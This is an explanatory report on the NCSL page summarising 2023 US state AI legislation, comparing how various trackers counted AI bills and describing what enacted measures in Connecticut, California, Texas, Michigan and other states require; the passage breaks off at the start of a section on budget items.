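# The NCSL Summary "Artificial Intelligence 2023 Legislation"

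## What is the 2023 summary, and how was it compiled?

"Artificial Intelligence 2023 Legislation" (the 2023 summary) was a public web page of the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL), an organisation that serves US state lawmakers. It listed the bills and resolutions about artificial intelligence (AI) that state legislatures took up in 2023. NCSL's *State Legislation Update* (2024) gives the closing totals, as of 10 January 2024, as at least 115 measures introduced and 27 enacted or adopted.

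The 2023 legislative sessions were the first full round after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. According to *State AI Regulations* (Culhane and Izaguirre, 2024), AI dominated technology policy that year after generative AI, which produces text or images on request, went mainstream. Congress held exploratory hearings but passed no significant AI bill, and states began to write their own rules. Some state bills responded directly to ChatGPT. In March, LexisNexis (2023) reported on a Massachusetts bill from Senator Barry Finegold that was described in its title as drafted with the help of ChatGPT.

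Other bills had older origins. Haigh (2023), in *Local governments are using A.I. to send kids to magnet school*, reported for the Associated Press that Connecticut's 2023 law on government AI followed an investigation by a Yale Law School clinic, which found that public bodies in the state already relied on AI for magnet school placements, bail decisions and the distribution of welfare. ChatGPT is a better explanation for why so many lawmakers turned to AI that year than for the content of their bills.

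NCSL is a bipartisan organisation that serves legislators and their staff in the fifty states, the commonwealths and the territories, with offices in Denver and Washington. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Hooshidary, Canada and Clark, 2024), an NCSL report, describes NCSL's services as research, technical assistance and opportunities for policymakers to exchange ideas. NCSL also lobbies for the states in Washington. This gives it a general interest in showing that states are active, but no obvious reason to favour one sort of AI bill over another.

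Heather Morton, who followed AI, cybersecurity, privacy and internet bills for NCSL, told Haigh what lawmakers wanted to know about AI in their own states: "Who's using it? How are you using it?" The 2023 summary suited these legislators well because it gave them examples from elsewhere and a way to reach the texts. The page has several borderline entries, which are less of a problem for someone drafting a bill than for someone trying to count AI laws.

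### Bills, resolutions and sessions

A bill proposes to change the law. A resolution requests a study or expresses the legislature's opinion. According to the Virginia General Assembly's *Glossary of Legislative Terms*, a resolution does not have the force of law and does not need the governor's signature. The term "measure" covers both bills and resolutions. A member introduces a measure by formally presenting the drafted text.

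A bill is called "enacted" once it has become law, which in Illinois can happen through the governor's approval, the governor's inaction or a veto procedure, according to the Illinois Association of County Board Members and Commissioners' *Legislative Glossary*. A successful resolution is instead called "adopted", which requires only the legislature's approval.

NCSL's figure of 27 combines enacted laws and adopted resolutions, which can differ greatly. Hawaii Senator Chris Lee told Haigh that lawmakers had passed no legislation governing AI in 2023 "because I think at the time, we didn't know what to do." Both chambers did pass Lee's resolution urging Congress to adopt safety guidelines. Under a heading such as "Enacted/Adopted", a resolution like that counts the same as a statute.

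A measure is pending while the legislature can still act on it and has failed once the legislature no longer can. Some failures are clear, as when Arizona Governor Katie Hobbs vetoed a bill that would have kept AI software out of voting machines. But most bills stall without being formally rejected, as MultiState's *2026 Legislative Session Dates* points out, and it can be hard to tell when one has failed.

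Carryover rules make this harder still. Many legislatures work in two-year cycles, and these rules let an unfinished bill continue from the first year into the second. NCSL's *Bills and Bill Processing*, an older guide, counted 43 legislative chambers with such a rule. Virginia carries bills over only from an even-numbered year to an odd one, so a bill left unfinished there in 2023 died with the session. In a state where the cycle began in 2023, a similar bill could still be pending when NCSL stopped updating the page.

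Every state legislature held a regular session in 2023, so members in every state could introduce AI bills. Andrews, in the NCSL brief *Legislative Sessions* (2017), counted 46 legislatures that meet in regular session every year and four that meet every second year: Montana, Nevada, North Dakota and Texas. All four met in 2023, according to NCSL's *2023 Legislative Session Calendar* (2023). They have no regular session in even-numbered years such as 2026, as NCSL's *2026 Legislative Session Calendar* (2026) shows. North Dakota and Texas both enacted measures that appear in the 2023 summary.

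### Entries and revisions

Much of the information here about individual entries comes from a copy, Richmond's *Summary of Enacted AI Legislation or Adopted Resolutions in 2023* (2024), which Ben Richmond, a law student at William & Mary, compiled from NCSL's page. It lists 21 measures from 17 states, six short of NCSL's total. It has no entry for Puerto Rico, although by late July 2023 NCSL counted Puerto Rico among the jurisdictions that had enacted or adopted a measure. A law's absence from the copy is therefore weak evidence that NCSL left it out.

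The summary identifies each measure by state and bill number. The letters in the number show the chamber where the measure began. North Dakota's H 1361 is a House bill, Connecticut's S 1103 is a Senate bill, and California's A 302 comes from the Assembly, that state's lower house. "SCR" marks a Senate concurrent resolution, which both chambers adopt. Most of the bill numbers in Richmond's copy link to the text on State Net, LexisNexis's legislative tracking system. Most of those link addresses contain NCSL's name as the client and request the current text. A reader who followed one after an amendment would expect to see the amended bill, with nothing on the list to show what the sponsor first proposed.

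Richmond wrote the descriptions in the copy, which run to a paragraph or more for the larger laws. NCSL's own descriptions seem to have been shorter, judging by its *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), slides for a New Mexico legislative committee in July. The slides cover North Dakota's H 1361 in one sentence, which says that it defines "person" to exclude AI, animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements". NCSL also sorted measures by status. A map in its January 2024 slides separates states with no AI legislation, states with introduced measures only, and states that had enacted a bill or adopted a resolution.

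NCSL revised the page as the sessions went on. *Legislative Responses to Recent Developments in Generative Artificial Intelligence*, by the law firm K&L Gates, cites a version of 18 April 2023. According to NCSL's 2023 calendar, only twelve of the fifty regular sessions had ended by that day, and Louisiana's had begun eight days earlier. Richmond gives enactment or adoption dates for sixteen measures. Twelve of those dates fall after 18 April, and the latest is 30 November, for two Michigan bills.

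The last known update came on 12 January 2024, just after the calendar's end dates for the New Jersey session (8 January) and the Illinois session (9 January). Any number quoted from the 2023 summary needs the version's date, because April and January figures describe very different stages of the legislative year.

### The thirteen categories

NCSL also grouped the measures by subject. Its January 2024 slides list thirteen categories, here in alphabetical order:

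- Appropriations
- Audit
- Education/Training
- Effect on Labor/Employment
- Elections
- Government Use
- Health Use
- Impact Assessment
- Notification
- Oversight/Governance
- Private Sector Use
- Responsible Use
- Studies

The slides don't define these labels, but most are clear from ordinary legislative usage. "Studies" probably covers bills that set up a task force or order a report. An appropriation sets aside public money for a purpose. "Notification" most likely means a duty to tell people something, such as that they are dealing with an AI system. "Oversight/Governance" concerns who supervises the use of AI and under what rules. "Responsible Use" is the vaguest label and could cover almost any bill that sets conditions on how people use AI.

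An impact assessment examines the effects a system may have, usually before anyone uses it. To guard against unlawful discrimination, Connecticut's S 1103 requires an impact assessment. An audit checks a system against some standard and may be repeated while the system is in use. NCSL's July 2023 slides describe two Washington state bills from 2022 that created a work group to examine how the state could periodically audit automated decision systems for fairness, transparency and accountability.

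"Government Use" describes who uses the system, "Health Use" the field, and "Audit" the legal tool, so one bill could carry several labels. Connecticut's S 1103 requires state agencies to inventory their AI systems, requires impact assessments, and creates a working group to recommend further policy, which would place it under at least "Government Use", "Impact Assessment" and "Studies". The category totals would then add up to more than the number of bills.

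### The inclusion rule

NCSL decided what counted as an AI bill largely by exclusion. According to Haigh, the list left out bills "focused on specific AI technologies, such as facial recognition or autonomous cars," which NCSL tracked separately. Richmond notes the same two exclusions in the January 2024 version, and NCSL's July slides put both subjects under the heading "Other Legislation".

NCSL did regard these technologies as AI. The introduction to its earlier list, *Legislation Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2022), names self-driving cars as a use of AI, which it describes as computer systems performing tasks that normally require human intelligence. That description is too broad to settle hard cases. News From The States' *AI is used widely, but lawmakers have set few rules* cites an NCSL report on how the lack of a uniform definition was also hampering legislators' attempts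 to write regulations.

In practice, the threshold for inclusion seems to have been low. Georgia's H 18 is a budget bill with a single item on AI. West Virginia's H 3214 sets up a pilot programme that uses AI and machine learning to assess road quality, but it defines neither term. Richmond's note on Texas's S 2085, which funds systems for notifying crime victims, reads "Not really AI related but on the tracker." Arizona's H 2482, also on the list, funds similar software and does mention AI, so the Texas bill may have been included because it resembles the Arizona one.

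The copied list includes at least one bill about a single application. Utah's H 61 sets requirements for software that detects guns on school property, a use of AI about as narrow as facial recognition. NCSL probably excluded only technologies that it was already tracking elsewhere.

Deepfakes, which are realistic but fabricated images, audio or video of people, fell on this boundary. NCSL mapped deepfake legislation separately from general AI measures in both its July and January slides, and it listed a separate page on AI in elections and campaigns among its web resources. But "Elections" was also one of the thirteen categories of AI legislation, so a bill on deepfakes in political campaigns could plausibly have gone on either side.

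The 2023 enactments suggest that NCSL decided such cases one by one. Its January slides list Michigan, Minnesota and Washington as the states that enacted election deepfake laws that year. Only Michigan's law, which requires disclosure of AI in political advertisements, appears among the AI enactments that Richmond copied. Minnesota's entry there is for a different law, S 2909, which orders a report on a law enforcement centre's use of AI and social media analysis tools, and Washington has no entry.

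The wording of the laws may explain why the AI list includes Michigan's election deepfake laws but not Minnesota's or Washington's. One of the two Michigan bills defines "artificial intelligence" for use in the other, which makes the pair hard to leave off a list of AI legislation. Alternatively, the Minnesota and Washington laws could be among the six measures missing from Richmond's copy. If the copy is right on this point, adding NCSL's deepfake enactments to its AI enactments would count Michigan twice, while using the AI list alone would miss the other two states' election laws.

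## How many bills did it count, and why do other counts of 2023 differ?

NCSL's final totals for 2023 were at least 115 measures introduced and 27 enacted or adopted. Other published counts range from 43 to 191 bills and from four to 49 laws. They differ mostly because the organisations defined an AI bill differently and stopped counting on different days. A few of the gaps remain unexplained.

### NCSL's figures over time

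The figures in the 2023 press reports are for states, not bills. Haigh reported NCSL's figures for late July, and Route Fifty's *Regulate AI?* (2023) took the same figures from an NCSL report in August. Stateline's *What is artificial intelligence?* (2023), published on 5 October, gave slightly lower ones. In a later article, NCSL (2024) reported that eighteen states and Puerto Rico had enacted or adopted measures. State legislators repeated that figure in an open letter published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, in late 2024.

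| Date | Introduced | Enacted or adopted | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late July 2023 | At least 25 states, Puerto Rico and the District of Columbia (DC) | 14 states and Puerto Rico | Haigh; Route Fifty |
| 5 October 2023 | At least 24 states and DC | At least 14 states | Stateline |
| 10 January 2024 | At least 115 measures | 27 measures | NCSL |
| 2024, looking back | Not given | 18 states and Puerto Rico | NCSL; IAPP |

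The figures published in October were probably compiled earlier. According to the *Summary of Enacted AI Legislation or Adopted Resolutions in 2023*, Richmond's copy of the list, Illinois enacted its bill on 4 August and California adopted a resolution on 23 August. A new count in October should therefore have included at least two more states than the July count. It is unclear why Stateline reports 24 states with introductions and Haigh reports 25.

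Michigan followed on 30 November. NCSL's final count of eighteen states is four higher than the July count, and Michigan, California and Illinois are three of those four.

### Different totals from the same page

People who worked through the 2023 summary themselves sometimes got different numbers from NCSL's. In *Mapping the Future* (29 February 2024), the law firm MBHB found that legislatures in 30 states, DC and Puerto Rico had proposed over 100 bills, and that seventeen states and Puerto Rico had enacted or adopted at least one. Richmond's copy also has seventeen states, one fewer than NCSL's figure.

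The missing state is most likely Hawaii, for which Richmond has no entry. *Six Years of Proposed AI Legislation Across the US States*, by Nazareno and Douglas-Glenn, tabulates NCSL's yearly lists and includes Hawaii's SR 123 among its examples of approved measures. *The State of State AI Laws* (2023), a survey by the privacy advocacy group EPIC, dates that resolution to April 2023.

Washington is another possibility, because Bloomberg Law's *US States Target AI With a Medley of Regulatory Measures* names it among six states that approved AI studies that year, and Richmond's copy omits it too. But if NCSL listed both Hawaii and Washington, and Richmond's seventeen states are right, NCSL should have counted nineteen.

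SR 123 is probably also one of the six measures missing from Richmond's copy. EPIC pairs it with a concurrent resolution, SCR 179, which NCSL may have listed separately. At least one more must come from Puerto Rico. Haigh also reported that North Dakota and West Virginia had created advisory bodies to study AI in state agencies, but Richmond lists only the personhood law for North Dakota and the road-quality pilot for West Virginia. Adding a separate measure for each body to the three above would bring Richmond's total from 21 to 26, but there is no confirmation that NCSL listed a measure for either body.

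Counts of introduced bills also differ. *Mapping the Rise in State-Level AI Regulation in the US*, published by the same law firm, MBHB, in September 2024, cites NCSL's page for around 130 bills. Nazareno and Douglas-Glenn counted 132. Both figures are consistent with NCSL's "at least 115", and NCSL may have added bills that it found late. Companion bills, which are matching proposals filed in both chambers, could also explain part of the difference, since one reader may count a pair once and another twice. EPIC's survey includes several such pairs from New York.

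IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* (2026) credits NCSL with an estimate of 86 bills focused on the private sector, in at least 25 states, Puerto Rico and DC. The July count covered the same places, so the estimate probably dates from mid-2023. It may have been the total for all AI bills at that point. When MBHB sorted the bills by subject in February 2024, its four groups added up to 99, and 40 of those concerned studies or inventories. That leaves far fewer than 86 that could be mainly about private companies.

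### Counts made under other rules

NCSL's list linked to bill texts on LexisNexis's State Net, but LexisNexis's own count was much higher. By mid-April 2023, LexisNexis had found 144 measures in 33 states that contained the phrase "artificial intelligence", more than NCSL's total for the whole year. Only about 30 of them appeared to deal substantially with the governance or ethics of AI. NCSL's threshold for including a bill was low, but it evidently required more than a mention of AI.

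The Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI (Stanford HAI) searched for the same phrase on the websites of all fifty legislatures. Its *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024) reports 150 bills proposed in 2023 and 38 passed. A bill counted as passed only if the phrase was still in its final version. Oddly, this twelve-month search found barely more than LexisNexis had found in under four months. One likely reason is that some state websites allowed searches only by title, which would miss a bill that mentions AI only in its text. LexisNexis also included resolutions.

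A keyword search picks up many laws that have little to do with AI. Stanford HAI used one to find national laws across 128 countries, then graded them, and judged only two of the 28 passed in 2023 to be fundamentally about AI. It published no such grades for state laws, but its state figures differ sharply from NCSL's list in places. It counts five laws for Virginia, which does not appear in Richmond's copy of the list, and seven for California, where Richmond's copy has one law and one resolution.

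The Stanford total has also changed. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) lists 49 state laws passed in 2023, eleven more than the previous year's edition, but lowers the number of bills proposed in Congress in 2023 from 181 to 171. The Index's figures for 2023 are therefore ambiguous unless cited with the edition.

The highest count of introductions is from BSA, a software industry group. Axios' *States fill the AI legislation void left by Congress* (2023) reported on 28 September that BSA had found at least 191 bills in 31 states, of which 14 had become law. BSA's total included 37 bills on deepfakes, which NCSL mostly tracked separately. Without them BSA would still have 154, so deepfakes explain at most half of the difference from NCSL's 115. Axios describes the bills only as "focused on artificial intelligence", which is too little detail about BSA's criteria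 to explain the rest. MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*, another tracker's web page, gives fewer than 200 bills for the year, which is consistent with either total.

BCLP's *U.S. state legislative bills on AI* (2023) is at the other end of the range. The law firm counted only bills that would regulate how businesses develop or use AI, and on 22 June its count was 43 bills in 21 states. Four had become law or were about to, 21 had failed and 18 were still active. BCLP discussed Connecticut's S 1103 but left it out of the total because that law governs state agencies.

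Culhane and Izaguirre, writing for the news organisation Politico, counted 20 AI laws in fifteen states at the end of January 2024. Eight concerned government use, three limited AI in campaign communications and six were privacy laws with rules on profiling. The other three presumably dealt with AI-generated pornography and research bodies, which the article mentions without giving numbers.

| Count | As of | Introduced | Became law | What was counted |
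|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCSL | 10 January 2024 | At least 115 | 27, including resolutions | AI measures, apart from subjects tracked separately |
| LexisNexis | Mid-April 2023 | 144 in 33 states | Some in nine states | Measures containing "artificial intelligence" |
| BCLP | 22 June 2023 | 43 in 21 states | 4 | Bills regulating business use of AI |
| BSA, in Axios | 28 September 2023 | At least 191 in 31 states | 14 | Bills focused on AI, including deepfakes |
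| Culhane and Izaguirre | 31 January 2024 | No count of their own | 20 in 15 states | AI laws, including privacy acts |
| Stanford HAI, 2024 edition | Full year 2023 | 150 | 38 | Bills containing "artificial intelligence" |

Writers who reuse these numbers tend to leave out the cutoff dates and counting rules. BSA's count of 191 bills covered 2023 "so far", with three months to go, but Culhane and Izaguirre give it as the total for the year. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) does the same with both the 191 bills and the 14 laws. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) gives "more than 40 bills" for 2023, citing another law firm, White & Case. That figure is close to BCLP's 43 and may rest on a similarly narrow rule, but a reader who saw only that figure would think there were fewer than half as many state bills as NCSL counted.

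### The consumer privacy acts

The four laws in BCLP's total are general consumer privacy acts from Indiana, Montana, Tennessee and Texas. They let people opt out of having a computer make certain important decisions about them, such as whether they get a job, a home or a loan. EPIC identifies them as Indiana's SB 5, Montana's SB 384, Tennessee's SB 73 and Texas's HB 4, and adds similar acts from Delaware and Oregon. Those six are probably the privacy laws in Politico's count.

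None of the six is in Richmond's copy. Indiana, Montana, Tennessee, Delaware and Oregon have no entries there, and the two Texas entries are for other bills. BCLP and Richmond both list AI laws from the same year, but their lists have no laws in common.

The six measures missing from Richmond's copy are unlikely to change this. Adding Indiana, Montana and Tennessee to his seventeen states would make twenty, and NCSL counted only eighteen. NCSL also had a separate page for such laws, on consumer data privacy. According to NCSL's slides, over 350 bills on that subject had been introduced and 50 enacted by 29 November 2023. Because there were so many, keeping them separate affects the AI total more than any borderline case within the list.

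Each choice suits a different reader. A company that wants to know which new laws restrict its software would learn more from BCLP's four acts than from most of NCSL's 27 measures. Someone studying how legislatures approached AI as a subject would find little in the privacy acts, which cover much more than automated decisions.

### Passage rates

Dividing the measures that passed by those introduced gives a passage rate:

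- NCSL: 27 / 115 = 23.5%
- BSA: 14 / 191 = 7.3%
- BCLP: 4 / 43 = 9.3%
- Stanford HAI, 2024 edition: 38 / 150 = 25.3%

The passage rates on NCSL's and BSA's lists differ because the counts include different things, so the gap does not mean that an AI bill on NCSL's list was three times as likely to pass. NCSL's rate is also a maximum for its own list, since "at least 115" may understate the number of introductions. With the 132 that Nazareno and Douglas-Glenn counted, the rate would be 20.5%.

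Resolutions push NCSL's rate up because they are easier to pass than bills. In Richmond's copy, California's SCR 17 and Louisiana's SCR 49 are resolutions, and Rhode Island's H 6423 only requests a report. Spending measures also push the rate up, because a state has to pass a budget every year or two and an AI item inside one is likely to become law whatever legislators think of AI. Georgia, Mississippi, New Mexico and North Carolina each have an entry that only funds an AI project or programme.

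Without these seven entries, 14 of Richmond's 21 remain. If none of the six missing measures was an ordinary law, NCSL's rate would fall to 14 / 115, or 12.2%. If all six were, it would be 20 / 115, or 17.4%. Both rates are somewhat too low because the 115 introductions also include resolutions and spending bills, whose numbers are not in NCSL's slides.

An early cut-off date lowers the share of bills counted as enacted. Eighteen of BCLP's 43 bills were still active in June, and four of the other 25, or 16%, had been enacted. BSA's September count preceded the enactment of California's A 302 on 13 October and Michigan's two bills on 30 November. If BSA would have counted all three, its full-year rate would be at least 17/191, or 8.9%. The counts changed even faster early in the session. On 24 March, LexisNexis counted 28 states with AI measures, of which only Georgia had enacted any. By mid-April,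 it counted 33 states with measures and nine with enactments.

Carryover affects both numbers in the enactment rate, bills introduced and bills enacted. EPIC's list of proposals for the 2023 session includes New Jersey bills from January 2022, which were still pending in the second year of that state's cycle. A tracker that includes such bills counts more introductions than one that takes only new filings, and it is not known whether NCSL included them. A bill introduced in 2023 can also pass too late to count as a 2023 enactment. Illinois's HB 3773, on automated hiring decisions, was introduced in February 2023 and is not among that year's enactments in Richmond's copy, but Nazareno and Douglas-Glenn, whose data run to the end of 2024, list it as approved.

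## What did the listed bills propose, and what became law?

Many bills introduced in 2023 would have restricted how businesses and agencies use AI. Most of the measures that passed instead directed governments to study AI, list the systems they already had, or pay for new ones.

### The introduced bills

The law firm MBHB sorted 99 of the bills on NCSL's list into four groups.

| Group | Bills | Where | Example |
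|---|---|---|---|
| Studies and inventories | 40 | 16 states and Puerto Rico | Illinois H 3563, a task force on generative AI |
| Limits on particular uses | 38 | 13 states and DC | Connecticut S 1103, on AI in state agencies |
| Bans on discriminatory use | 10 | 7 states and DC | New York A 843, on car insurance prices |
| Disclosure | 11 | 4 states | Pennsylvania H 1663, on health insurers |

The limits ranged from rules for one field, such as mental health or film, to rules for any organisation above a certain size. EPIC describes an Illinois bill, HB 1002, that would have required diagnostic algorithms to be certified and let patients opt out of them. New York's A 843 would have stopped car insurers from adjusting their pricing formulas for age, sex or education. Pennsylvania's H 1663 would have made health insurers disclose when they used AI to judge whether a treatment was necessary,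 and give the algorithm and its training data to the state's Insurance Department. The New York and Pennsylvania bills were still pending in February 2024.

MBHB seems to have put each bill in only one group. For example, it lists Connecticut's S 1103 as a limit on use, although the bill also requires inventories and targets discrimination. The groups show roughly what the bills emphasized, but not how many bills contained each kind of rule.

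Restrictive bills had organised opponents. Bloomberg Law reported that a California bill stalled in July after technology lobbyists called it too broad and business groups objected to letting people sue over algorithmic discrimination. Its projected $20 million cost also hurt its chances, as the state had a $32 billion deficit. Task forces cost less and don't threaten businesses, which probably helps explain why so many bills creating them passed.

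### Who the enacted measures bind

Richmond's *Summary of Enacted AI Legislation or Adopted Resolutions in 2023* contains 21 measures, which can be grouped by who has to act or who gets money. Each measure is counted once, by its main effect.

| Main effect | Measures | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Government studies, lists or assesses AI | California A 302, Connecticut S 1103, Illinois H 3563, Louisiana SCR 49, Minnesota S 2909, Rhode Island H 6423, Texas H 2060 | 7 |
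| Government funds, buys or pilots AI | Arizona H 2482, Georgia H 18, Maryland H 622, Mississippi S 3000, New Mexico S 192, North Carolina H 259, Texas S 2085, Utah H 61, West Virginia H 3214 | 9 |
| Private parties have new duties | Georgia H 203, Michigan H 5141 and H 5143 | 3 |
| Principles or legal status | California SCR 17, North Dakota H 1361 | 2 |

Sixteen of the 21 measures therefore concern what government studies, lists, funds or buys. Only three concern duties on private parties, and one of those, Michigan's H 5143, only supplies a definition for its companion bill. Even if all six measures missing from Richmond's copy put duties on companies, the total would be nine of 27.

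Some entries involve both government and business. Utah's H 61 sets conditions only for vendors that want to sell gun-detection software to schools. Connecticut's S 1103 reaches businesses through their contracts with the state. In AGORA, a database of AI laws, *California AB 302 (2023)* (2023) classifies California's A 302 as applying mainly to government, and the entries for the Connecticut and Texas acts classify those acts the same way.

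### Connecticut: inventories and impact assessments

The Connecticut General Assembly's S 1103, *An Act Concerning Artificial Intelligence, Automated Decision-Making and Personal Data Privacy* (2023), has the most detailed rules for government AI of any bill on the list. It requires the Department of Administrative Services to publish a yearly inventory of all AI systems used by state agencies, starting by the end of 2023. Each entry gives the system's name, vendor and capabilities, whether it made, informed or "materially" supported a decision, and whether anyone assessed its impact before it went into use. The Judicial Department, which administers the courts, keeps its own inventory.

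Since 1 February 2024, an agency must assess whether an AI system would lead to unlawful discrimination or an unlawful disparate impact (worse results for a protected group) before introducing it. The agency may not introduce the system if the agency's head concludes that it would. The agency does the assessment itself, under procedures from the state's Office of Policy and Management, and the Department of Administrative Services keeps checking systems already in use. The act sets no penalty for an agency that skips the assessment.

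Some published summaries of the act are inaccurate. Richmond mentions the assessment duty only for the Judicial Department, although the duty also applies to state agencies. EPIC and MultiState's *AI Policy Overview* both report that the act created an Office of Artificial Intelligence, but the enacted text does not create one. Both reports may be based on an earlier draft, since IAPP's *Connecticut takes a first stab at regulating government use of AI* (2023) found the final version less ambitious than the original proposal.

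The only rule the act adds for businesses is that any state contract signed from October 2023 onward must require the contractor to comply with the applicable parts of Connecticut's consumer privacy law.

The act also set up a working group to recommend rules for government and consider rules for the private sector. Four of its ten voting members represented industries that develop or use AI. The group issued its final report in February 2024. According to MultiState, lawmakers put many of its recommendations into a broader AI bill.

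The inventory published by the Connecticut Department of Administrative Services lists 28 systems, including ChatGPT, Grammarly and Microsoft Teams. The department marks all 28 as assessed, but only the security software CrowdStrike as having a role in decisions.

That seems too few under the act's wording, which covers systems that merely inform a decision. One system marked "No" checks claims submitted to the state for fraud. Another scores students' written answers, and teachers can accept or override the score. The inventory also lists no system for assigning students to magnet schools, one of the uses that prompted the law. The state may have stopped using such a system, or a body outside the act's definition of a state agency may run it.

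### California: high-risk systems

California's A 302 covers fewer systems but requires more information about each. The text in LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2023) defines an automated decision system as a computational process that issues a simplified output, such as a score or recommendation, to assist or replace human judgement. A system is "high-risk" if the decision it assists or replaces has "a legal or similarly significant effect", for example on someone's housing, job, health care or treatment in the justice system.

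The Department of Technology must list every such system that state agencies use, develop, buy or propose. It must describe each system's benefits, the alternatives, the data it uses and any safeguards against error and bias. The University of California, the Legislature and the courts are exempt.

The first inventory was empty. According to the California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System* (2025), 198 of 204 agencies replied and none reported a high-risk system. The second, the California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2026), has six systems in use:

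- three at the corrections department, for assessing prisoners and people on parole
- two at California State University, for monitoring exams and detecting AI-written work
- one at the Employment Development Department, for detecting fraud in unemployment claims

It also includes a tool in development for checking cannabis packaging and a discontinued trial of a language model for reviewing job applications.

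The corrections department gives people a risk score from 1 to 5 based on factors such as age, gender and criminal record. A score of 5 excludes a person from programmes that prepare prisoners for release in the community and leads to stricter supervision on parole. The department cannot change an automated score, so anyone who disputes one must appeal to the county that supplied the criminal record.

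Several of these systems were in use well before the empty inventory. KPBS's *California admits using high-risk AI* (2026) reports that the corrections department had used one of them, COMPAS, for at least a decade. The employment department's fraud detection had paused benefits for 600,000 people in late 2020. The Department of Technology attributed the longer list to a more thorough review, including meetings with agencies. But it interviewed only agencies that had reported a high-risk system. Such interviews can lead agencies to withdraw a system from the list, as six did, but are unlikely to uncover one that an agency never reported.

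Victoria Copeland and Stevie Glaberson, researchers at UCLA and Georgetown Law, make this criticism in CalMatters' *Why California's AI transparency law for state government use was destined to fail* (2026). When they requested the data behind the first inventory, they received a spreadsheet with "no" beside every agency. They name two systems still missing in 2026, one of which has led to cuts in home care for disabled people. They also object to the whole approach, because keeping an inventory means accepting that agencies will use these systems and building a bureaucracy around them.

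Their case against unverified self-reporting is strong, because the state went from reporting none to reporting six largely by asking again. Their claim that the law failed altogether is less convincing, since the second inventory gives details of how the systems affect people. The reports are due to end in 2029. In January 2026 the state Senate passed a bill to continue them until 2032, according to BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 719* (2025).

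### Texas and Illinois: advisory bodies

The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 2060* created a seven-member council to study AI in state government. It had one member from each legislative chamber, the head of the state's technology department or a designee, and four experts chosen by the governor, one each in ethics, AI, policing and constitutional rights. The council could recommend policy but not make it. By the time it began work, more than a third of state agencies used some form of AI, according to a 2022 report cited by Undark (2024).

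Agencies in the executive and legislative branches had to submit inventories of all their automated decision systems by 1 July 2024, regardless of risk. For each system, they had to state the costs, the data it used, and whether it had a known bias, had been independently tested, or was untested for bias. GovTech's *State Agencies Due to Submit AI Inventories* reports that the council met with agencies three times that spring and early summer. The council's own report was due in December, and the law abolished the council on 1 January 2025.

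*Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) lists a 2024 report from the council. According to MultiState, a Texas House committee on AI also published an initial report in May 2024, and the two are easy to confuse.

Texas continued to work on government use of AI after the council ended. H 2060 had raised the question of whether the state needed a code of ethics for government AI, and the technology department later proposed one with seven principles, according to GovTech's *DIR Proposes Statewide AI Code of Ethics for Government Use*. The Texas Legislature also created a new AI council, starting in January 2026. Treon reports that every agency took part in a review early that year, with a final report expected in the fall.

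Illinois's H 3563 set up a task force on generative AI, with a report due by the end of 2024. The task force's subjects included consumer protection, schools, civil liberties, cybersecurity and jobs. Richmond notes that its members included legislators, technical experts, and people from two labour organisations and the state's associations of teachers and principals. Migineishvili and colleagues list its report as published in 2024.

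Migineishvili and colleagues scored 18 state reports, including those from Connecticut, Illinois and Texas, on how they discussed AI's benefits and risks in each sector. On government services, the 18 reports together received 83% of the possible points for discussing benefits and 58% for discussing risks. Because these scores are combined, any one of the three reports could be more balanced. Still, the scores suggest that a law ordering a study of AI should not count as a sign of opposition to AI.

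None of these laws gives a person affected by a government system a new way to challenge it. California's A 302 requires the state's inventory to describe any existing appeal process, but does not require agencies to have one. Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues distinguish between a duty on an agency and a right that a person can use in *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026). They warn that inventories may build public trust in government AI before any binding way to contest it exists. Their evidence comes mainly from North Carolina, but the 2023 laws in Connecticut, California and Texas also require inventories without creating a binding way to contest the systems listed.

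### Three definitions of AI

Connecticut's definition is the broadest of the three compared here. A system needs to meet only one of several criteria, such as working without much human oversight, learning from data, solving tasks that require human-like perception or planning, or using techniques "designed to approximate a cognitive task". This breadth may be why ordinary office software appears in the state's inventory.

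Texas's definition of AI requires a system both to interpret data about its environment in order to act or imitate intelligent behaviour, and to learn by analysing how its earlier actions affected that environment. Read literally, this could exclude a chatbot that stops learning once its training ends. The inventories avoid this problem because they cover any algorithm that uses data analysis to make or support government decisions, whether or not it counts as AI.

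Rhode Island's H 6423 calls for the state to report on its use of algorithmic decisions and their biases. As quoted by Stateline, the bill defines AI as computerised tools that act in a way that "resembles human cognitive abilities" when they solve problems or perform tasks. The definition lists machine learning and language processing as examples, so it clearly covers chatbots, and it does not require a system to learn.

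For example, a fixed formula that adds up points for age and past convictions falls outside Texas's definition of AI because it does not learn, but it belongs in the Texas inventory if an agency uses it to support decisions. In Connecticut and Rhode Island, it counts as AI only if scoring a person's risk is considered a human-like task. Two states with the same software could therefore report different numbers of AI systems.

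### Duties on private parties

Michigan's H 5141 requires political advertisements and prerecorded calls made wholly or substantially with AI to disclose that use. Richmond reports that the notice in an advertisement must last at least four seconds and be as large as the other text. The fine is up to $250 for a first violation and up to $1,000 for each later one, which is small compared with the cost of a television campaign.

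The law protects broadcasters that show such an advertisement in genuine news coverage, if they make its origin clear. Online platforms avoid liability if they can show they prohibit unlabelled AI advertisements. The law therefore mainly burdens campaigns and other political advertisers rather than the companies that make AI tools.

The companion bill, H 5143, defines AI as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by humans. The definition closely follows the one in the federal National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. Both Michigan laws took effect on 13 February 2024.

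Georgia's H 203, which concerns automated eye tests for glasses and contact lenses, requires devices that use AI to comply with health privacy law and accommodate people with disabilities. None of the 21 measures puts a general duty on companies that develop AI.

### AI is not a person

North Dakota's H 1361 excludes AI from the state's legal definition of a person. Organisations remain legal persons, which lets a company own property or sue. No AI system had that status in North Dakota, so the law ruled it out in advance and changed nothing in practice.

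Its sponsor, Representative Cole Christensen, told Bloomberg Law that the state needed to protect the rights of human beings as AI advanced. Idaho had passed a similar law in 2022. According to NCSL's slides, that law also preserved the existing legal status of companies and towns.

### Budget items and pilots

The sums in these entries vary widely, as Richmond's descriptions show:

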